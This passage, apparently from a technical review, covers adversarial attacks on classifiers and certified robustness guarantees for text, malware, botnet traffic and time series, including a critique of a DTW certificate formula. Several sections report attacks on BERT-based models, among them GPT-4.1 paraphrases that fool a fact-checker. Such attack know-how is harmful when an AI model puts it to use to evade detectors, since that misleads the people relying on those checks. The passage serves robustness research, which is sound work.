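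Comparing the quality of successful attacks has a similar problem, because a weak attack may succeed only on texts that need little change. Guo and colleagues therefore exclude from their quality comparison any attack whose success rate is more than 20% below the others'.

### Does training on unrealistic attacks help?

An attack that is easy to detect might still be useful for training a model. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, says that obvious errors in altered text are acceptable only if the purpose is to make the model more robust. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether training on unrealistic attacks makes models more robust to realistic ones.

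In one study, researchers trained models on altered inputs with the correct labels, which they called hardening, and then attacked them with a realistic attack. Unrealistic attacks are appealing because they are faster. AIMED, which alters working Windows malware and checks that it still runs, takes 45 seconds per example, while PGD, which only changes the numbers the model receives, takes 0.002 seconds.

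For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells words. For network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers), the unrealistic attack was PGD and the realistic one was FENCE, which keeps related features, such as packet counts and total bytes, consistent with each other. The table shows the share of attacked inputs that each model classified correctly.

| Inputs | Realistic attack | No hardening | Unrealistic hardening | Realistic hardening |
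|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News items | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

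Training on unrealistic examples gave complete protection for botnet traffic, a little for text and practically none for malware. Using four times as many examples didn't help with text or malware. Of the three botnet results, the one on Neris is the most convincing. On Rbot, the detector scored only 63.5 on ordinary traffic, on a scale where 50 is chance, so its resistance to attacks means little.

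The results for text are harder to interpret because the researchers counted TextFooler as realistic. Morris and colleagues' ratings, and the survey Dyrmishi and colleagues published a year later, suggest that it often isn't. But the test does show that training on misspellings protects less against synonym attacks than training on synonym attacks does, even against PWWS, which neither model had trained on.

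Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the directions in which the attacks move an input. PGD and FENCE moved botnet traffic in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.97, but the unrealistic malware attacks had a similarity of only 0.39 to AIMED. Direction can't be the whole explanation, because DeepWordBug and TextFooler had similarities of about 0.9 and the protection was still partial. The researchers add that DeepWordBug's examples covered a smaller region of the model's internal representation.

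An attack that followed formal rules was not useful for training either. MoEvA2, another attack on the malware detector, satisfied every constraint the researchers had written down, but training the detector on its examples left accuracy against AIMED at 75.75%.

Other results for text are mixed. Morris and colleagues found that training on successful attacks made no significant difference to robustness, whether the attacks followed the loose rules or the strict ones. Hauser and colleagues cut TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 90.47% to 29.79% by randomly replacing words with loosely similar ones during training. They allowed up to 40% of the words to change and concede that such texts may not be valid inputs.

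### What strict rules can hide

The botnet results are a good argument for loose constraints. None of PGD's altered records could have come from real traffic, but they still revealed a real weakness, because the attack mainly changed the number of bytes sent from port 443, which was also the feature FENCE exploited most. Singh and colleagues make a similar case for loose constraints in security tests in finance, law and medicine, where finding as many failures as possible may matter more than realistic wording.

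Strict rules can also exclude valid attacks. Hauser and colleagues object that Morris and colleagues' similarity thresholds exclude many lower-scoring replacements that people accepted. Chiang and Lee found that high thresholds can remove true synonyms. Success rates of 5% to 15% may therefore understate how often a valid attack exists.

These results also apply only to the kind of change the researchers allowed. Morris and colleagues concluded that models were fairly robust to existing synonym attacks, but left open whether BERT is also robust to paraphrases that preserve the meaning. Cen and colleagues' results suggest that it can be vulnerable to them. When GPT-4.1 rewrote whole claims, 51.66% of its attempts both fooled a BERT-based fact-checker and passed the check that the rewrite still made the false claim.

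## What does a robustness guarantee cover under each distance?

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a better attack might succeed. Some researchers therefore try to prove that no allowed change to an input can alter the model's answer. A certified radius is a distance from the input within which such a proof holds. For example, if a model has a certified radius of two character edits for a given text, it gives the same answer for every text within two edits of that one.

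Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and for which a proof shows that no allowed change alters the prediction. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while testing with an attack gives an upper bound. Both bounds depend on which changes researchers choose in advance to allow, and the proof doesn't show whether anyone would notice those changes.

### Bounds and votes

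Interval bound propagation calculates lower and upper bounds on each number inside a network over all allowed inputs, one layer at a time. Suppose an attacker may swap a word for only one other word, and their vectors are (0.2, −0.1) and (0.6, 0.3). If a unit in the network computes 2a − b from a vector (a, b), its output must lie between 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 2 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.3. Repeating this for every layer gives a range for the final scores. If the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case, no allowed swap can change the answer.

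These bounds are safe but loose. The two words actually give 0.5 and 0.9, and the extremes come from combinations that match neither word. The bounds get looser with each layer, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that for BERT they become too loose to use.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) compared such guarantees with ordinary testing. It allowed up to three typos in short film reviews, each replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,951 such versions, few enough to check them all.

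| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy when every version must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial (on attacked texts) | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| To satisfy interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Adversarial training looked more effective than it was because the attack used to test it missed most of the model's failures. Huang and colleagues found them by checking every allowed change to the text, and some were as simple as changing "seen" to "sern".

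Randomised smoothing doesn't need to look inside the network. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and takes a majority vote. A small change to the input barely changes the mix of copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. For numerical data, the copies usually contain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, the answer stays the same for every change with a Euclidean size below

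σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) credits this condition to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. With σ = 0.5 and 95% of the votes, the radius is 0.5 × 1.645, or 0.82. For the five-point series with one spike, this covers adding 0.3 to every value (a distance of 0.67) but not moving the spike by one step (1.41). Because a program can only sample the copies, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%.

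### Synonym lists

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets an attacker replace every word of a film review with any of up to eight neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding. A language model removed replacements that made the text too unlikely, which left a typical review with about 10³¹ allowed versions. For 74.2% of the reviews, the best model trained with interval bounds was provably right on every version. A genetic attack lowered its accuracy only to 75.0%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these figures. This training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

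The meaning of this guarantee depends on the lists of allowed replacements. Suppose a sentence has ten replaceable words with four alternatives each. Each position then has five options, including the original word, so the set contains 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sentences. If one alternative in each list has the wrong meaning, only 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sentences, or about 11%, contain no wrong words. Most of the replacements in earlier synonym attacks were not true synonyms in context, so one wrong alternative in four is not a pessimistic assumption.

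The same set leaves out ordinary paraphrases. "I saw it yesterday" can't become "Yesterday I saw it", and "decent" can't become "not bad", because each word must keep its place. Huang and colleagues list paraphrases among the attacks that their guarantee does not cover.

Jia and colleagues also considered making a model treat all neighbouring words as the same word, which would guarantee robustness automatically. But grouping words with their neighbours, their neighbours' neighbours and so on put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into a single group, including both "good" and "bad". Another 24,389 words had no neighbours, so the guarantee covers no substitutions for nearly half the vocabulary. Jia and colleagues kept successive substitutions from drifting away from the original word by taking every replacement from that word's list, much as Hauser and colleagues later did when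 they tightened TextFooler.

Newer methods mostly improve the proof and keep the synonym lists. *S-GBT* (2026) still takes a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding as its synonyms. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to language models by masking random words and replacing them with similar ones. The choice of random replacements matters too. In the 2022 comparison, SAFER, an earlier smoothing method, linked many unrelated words, and making it more robust lowered its ordinary accuracy from 96% to 82%.

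### Edit distance

Interval bounds need fixed-length inputs, so they can't directly handle insertions and deletions. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) instead calculates the most that a single character edit can change the gap between the scores of two classes. If the correct class leads by 2.5 and one edit can change the gap by at most 1, two edits can't change the answer.

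The paper's best model for news topics was right on 74.8% of unaltered items. It was provably right on 38.80% when an attacker could make one edit, and on 13.93% with two. Checking every possible single edit showed that it was right on 62.07%, so much of the drop from 74.8% to 38.80% comes from the looseness of the bound. The method takes about a hundredth of a second per item, compared with 29 seconds for checking every edit. It works only for convolutional networks, not for transformers, which BERT and current language models use.

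*RS-Del* (2023) introduced random deletion, which works with any classifier. The method makes many copies of the text and deletes most of the words in each at random, and the classifier's label for each copy counts as one vote. Suppose each word has a 90% chance of deletion and an attacker replaces r words. All the replaced words are deleted in a share 0.9^r of the copies, and these copies are the same as they would have been for the original text. The attacker can therefore change at most 1 − 0.9^r of the votes.

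Replacing five words (r = 5) can change at most 41% of the votes. A class that had 95% therefore keeps at least 54%, and still wins if there are only two classes. With six replacements it could fall to 48%, so the certified radius is five words. The method only deletes words, but the guarantee also covers insertions because deletion can remove an inserted word. *CERT-ED* (2024) proves that replacements are the worst case, so a radius of five covers any mixture of five word edits.

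*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, which usually remain recognisable even then. At the 90% setting, the average certified radius was 2.86 words for film reviews and 6.25 for emails in a spam dataset. Those texts average about 230 words, so the radii are roughly 1% and 3% of the length, while attacks on text routinely change 10% or more of the words.

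The number of texts in a certified set is a poor way to compare guarantees. For film reviews from the same collection, the median was about 6 × 10¹⁴ texts for AdaptDel, which uses edit distance, and 10³¹ for the synonym lists. But the edit-distance set includes texts with insertions and deletions, which the synonym set doesn't, and most of its texts are nonsense because any word can go anywhere.

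### From Euclidean distance to dynamic time warping

Most certificates for time series use Lp norms. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) applies smoothing to classifiers and mentions earlier work that combined smoothing with summary statistics. An Lp certificate may not guarantee any robustness under dynamic time warping (DTW), the distance that stretches or compresses time before comparing two series. In the five-point example, moving the spike gives a DTW distance of 0, but a Euclidean radius of 0.82 doesn't cover that move, so it can't guarantee even the smallest DTW radius. A DTW radius does cover every change of the same Euclidean size, by the containment theorem of Belkhouja and colleagues.

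A large enough Euclidean radius can cover every change that stretching a series in time might produce. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Fortifying Time Series* to build what they describe as the first certificate for DTW. It applies to detectors that give each window of 50 time steps an anomaly score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The attacker knows everything about the detector and wants either to hide an anomaly or to cause a false alarm.

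The method first obtains a Euclidean radius r. It adds Gaussian noise to 1,000 copies of the series, scores them all and uses the median score. If an attacker changes the series by at most r, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the old scores:

Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ)

When r and σ are both 0.5, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If an alarm's 16th percentile is above the threshold, no change of size 0.5 can turn the alarm off.

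The next step is to construct a band around the original series. At each time step, the band runs from the lowest to the highest original value within w steps, where w is the warping window (four steps in the main tests). A point inside the band might contribute nothing to the DTW distance, but a point outside it must contribute at least its distance from the band. Combining these distances gives the Keogh lower bound, which the DTW distance can never fall below.

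Let Δᵢ be the largest change at step i that stays inside the band, M the largest of these values, and R = √(Σ Δᵢ²). An attacker may be able to change the series by R without any DTW cost, so the certificate gives no DTW radius unless r is greater than R. If it is, Liu and colleagues give the DTW radius as

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M

This formula overstates the guarantee because it assumes that the attacker puts all the excess on one time step, and spreading it over several can be worse. For the series (0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4), with a window of one step and a Euclidean radius of 2.9, R is 2.24, M is 1 and the formula gives 1.1. The series (0, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 4, 4) has a DTW distance of 1.0 from the original, so it falls within the formula's guarantee. But its Euclidean distance from the original is 3, which is outside the radius that the proof relies on.

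The safe DTW radius is r − R, or 0.66 here, because the total change can't exceed R plus the part outside the band, and that part can't exceed the DTW distance. For stretches of 50 steps, the published formula can give a radius up to about seven times too large. The idea of converting a Euclidean guarantee into a DTW one is still sound, and the error in the formula doesn't affect which inputs get a radius above zero.

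### How strong the DTW certificate is

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets. The average radii ranged from 0.011 to 0.351, with noise of σ = 0.5.

| Data | Detector | F1 before smoothing | F1 after smoothing | Inputs with a radius above 0 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 99.46% | 0.189 |
| SMAP (NASA telemetry) | COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 51.06% | 0.037 |
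| UCR-1 | DeepSVDDTS | 0.813 | 0.984 | 74.89% | 0.351 |
| UCR-1 | TimesNet | 0.886 | 0.845 | 25.30% | 0.011 |
| Credit cards | COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.86% | 0.232 |

These radii are probably too large, even apart from the problem with the formula. With 1,000 copies and the stated 99.9% confidence, the highest score is a reliable upper limit only for percentiles up to about the 99.3rd. This caps the Euclidean radius at about 1.23, and the DTW radius can't be larger. Yet the paper reports maximum radii above 2.2 on three datasets, so either the calculation or the stated settings must be wrong.

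In the credit-card result, nearly every input has a guarantee, but the detector has become almost useless. A detector that hardly reacts to its input is easy to certify, so a high share of certified inputs doesn't show that the detector works.

A wider warping window makes the guarantee harder to obtain because the attacker can move points further in time. For one detector on server data, widening the window from 2 to 10 steps reduced the share of inputs with a guarantee from 82.75% to 71.05%. A guarantee for a window of four steps doesn't cover a spike that moves by five.

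Liu and colleagues also attacked the COUTA detector with a DTW budget of 1.0. On UCR-1, its F1 was 0.084 without a defence, 0.761 with ordinary smoothing and 0.948 with the new method. The results are encouraging, but the guarantee mostly doesn't cover them because the budget was far above the average certified radius. The DTW certificate also can't explain the improvement, because calculating a radius doesn't change the detector's decisions. The more likely causes are the median score and a step that removes some of the added noise.

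### Events

*Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) trains spiking networks with certified methods and sets limits for different types of input. *PAFS* (2026) mentions a later formal guarantee by Mukhoty and colleagues, and separately lists attacks on spike timing. A limited search found no certificate designed for retimed or reordered events, though one may exist.

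A Euclidean certificate on a grid of events would cover the retiming of very few events. In a binary grid, moving an event to an empty time bin alters two entries, a change of √2 however far the event moves. A radius of 2 would therefore cover two moved events. One of the event-camera attacks moved 4,000 events, which would be a change of about 89.

A model that receives only the number of events in each time window is already guaranteed to be robust to retiming within windows. Random deletion might provide a guarantee for other models, because it applies to sequences in general. Retiming one event would count as a deletion and an insertion, whatever the size of the shift, so even moving every event by a microsecond would count as changing the whole recording.

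### When a true guarantee misleads

A guarantee can require a model to give the wrong answer. If a model labels "This film is good" positive with a certified radius of one word, it must also label "This film is not good" positive. A radius of one character has the same problem, since changing one letter turns "now" into "not". This matters less when classifying news by topic, since a story about football is still about football after "not" is added. *AdaptDel* acknowledges the problem, calling edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for preserved meaning.

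DTW has a similar problem with heartbeats, since a regular and an irregular rhythm can have a DTW distance of 0. Any DTW certificate whose window allows the shift between them would require the model to give both traces the same diagnosis. A larger certified radius is therefore an improvement only if every input within it has the same correct label.

The guarantee can also fail to cover changes that people wouldn't notice. Three invisible characters leave a sentence looking the same on screen, but they count as three edits, so a guarantee with a radius of two edits doesn't cover them. On a flat stretch of 50 time steps, a DTW radius of 0.1 covers a constant offset of only 0.014, because the differences at each step add up. An operator used to a drifting sensor might overlook an offset ten times as large, which the guarantee wouldn't cover.
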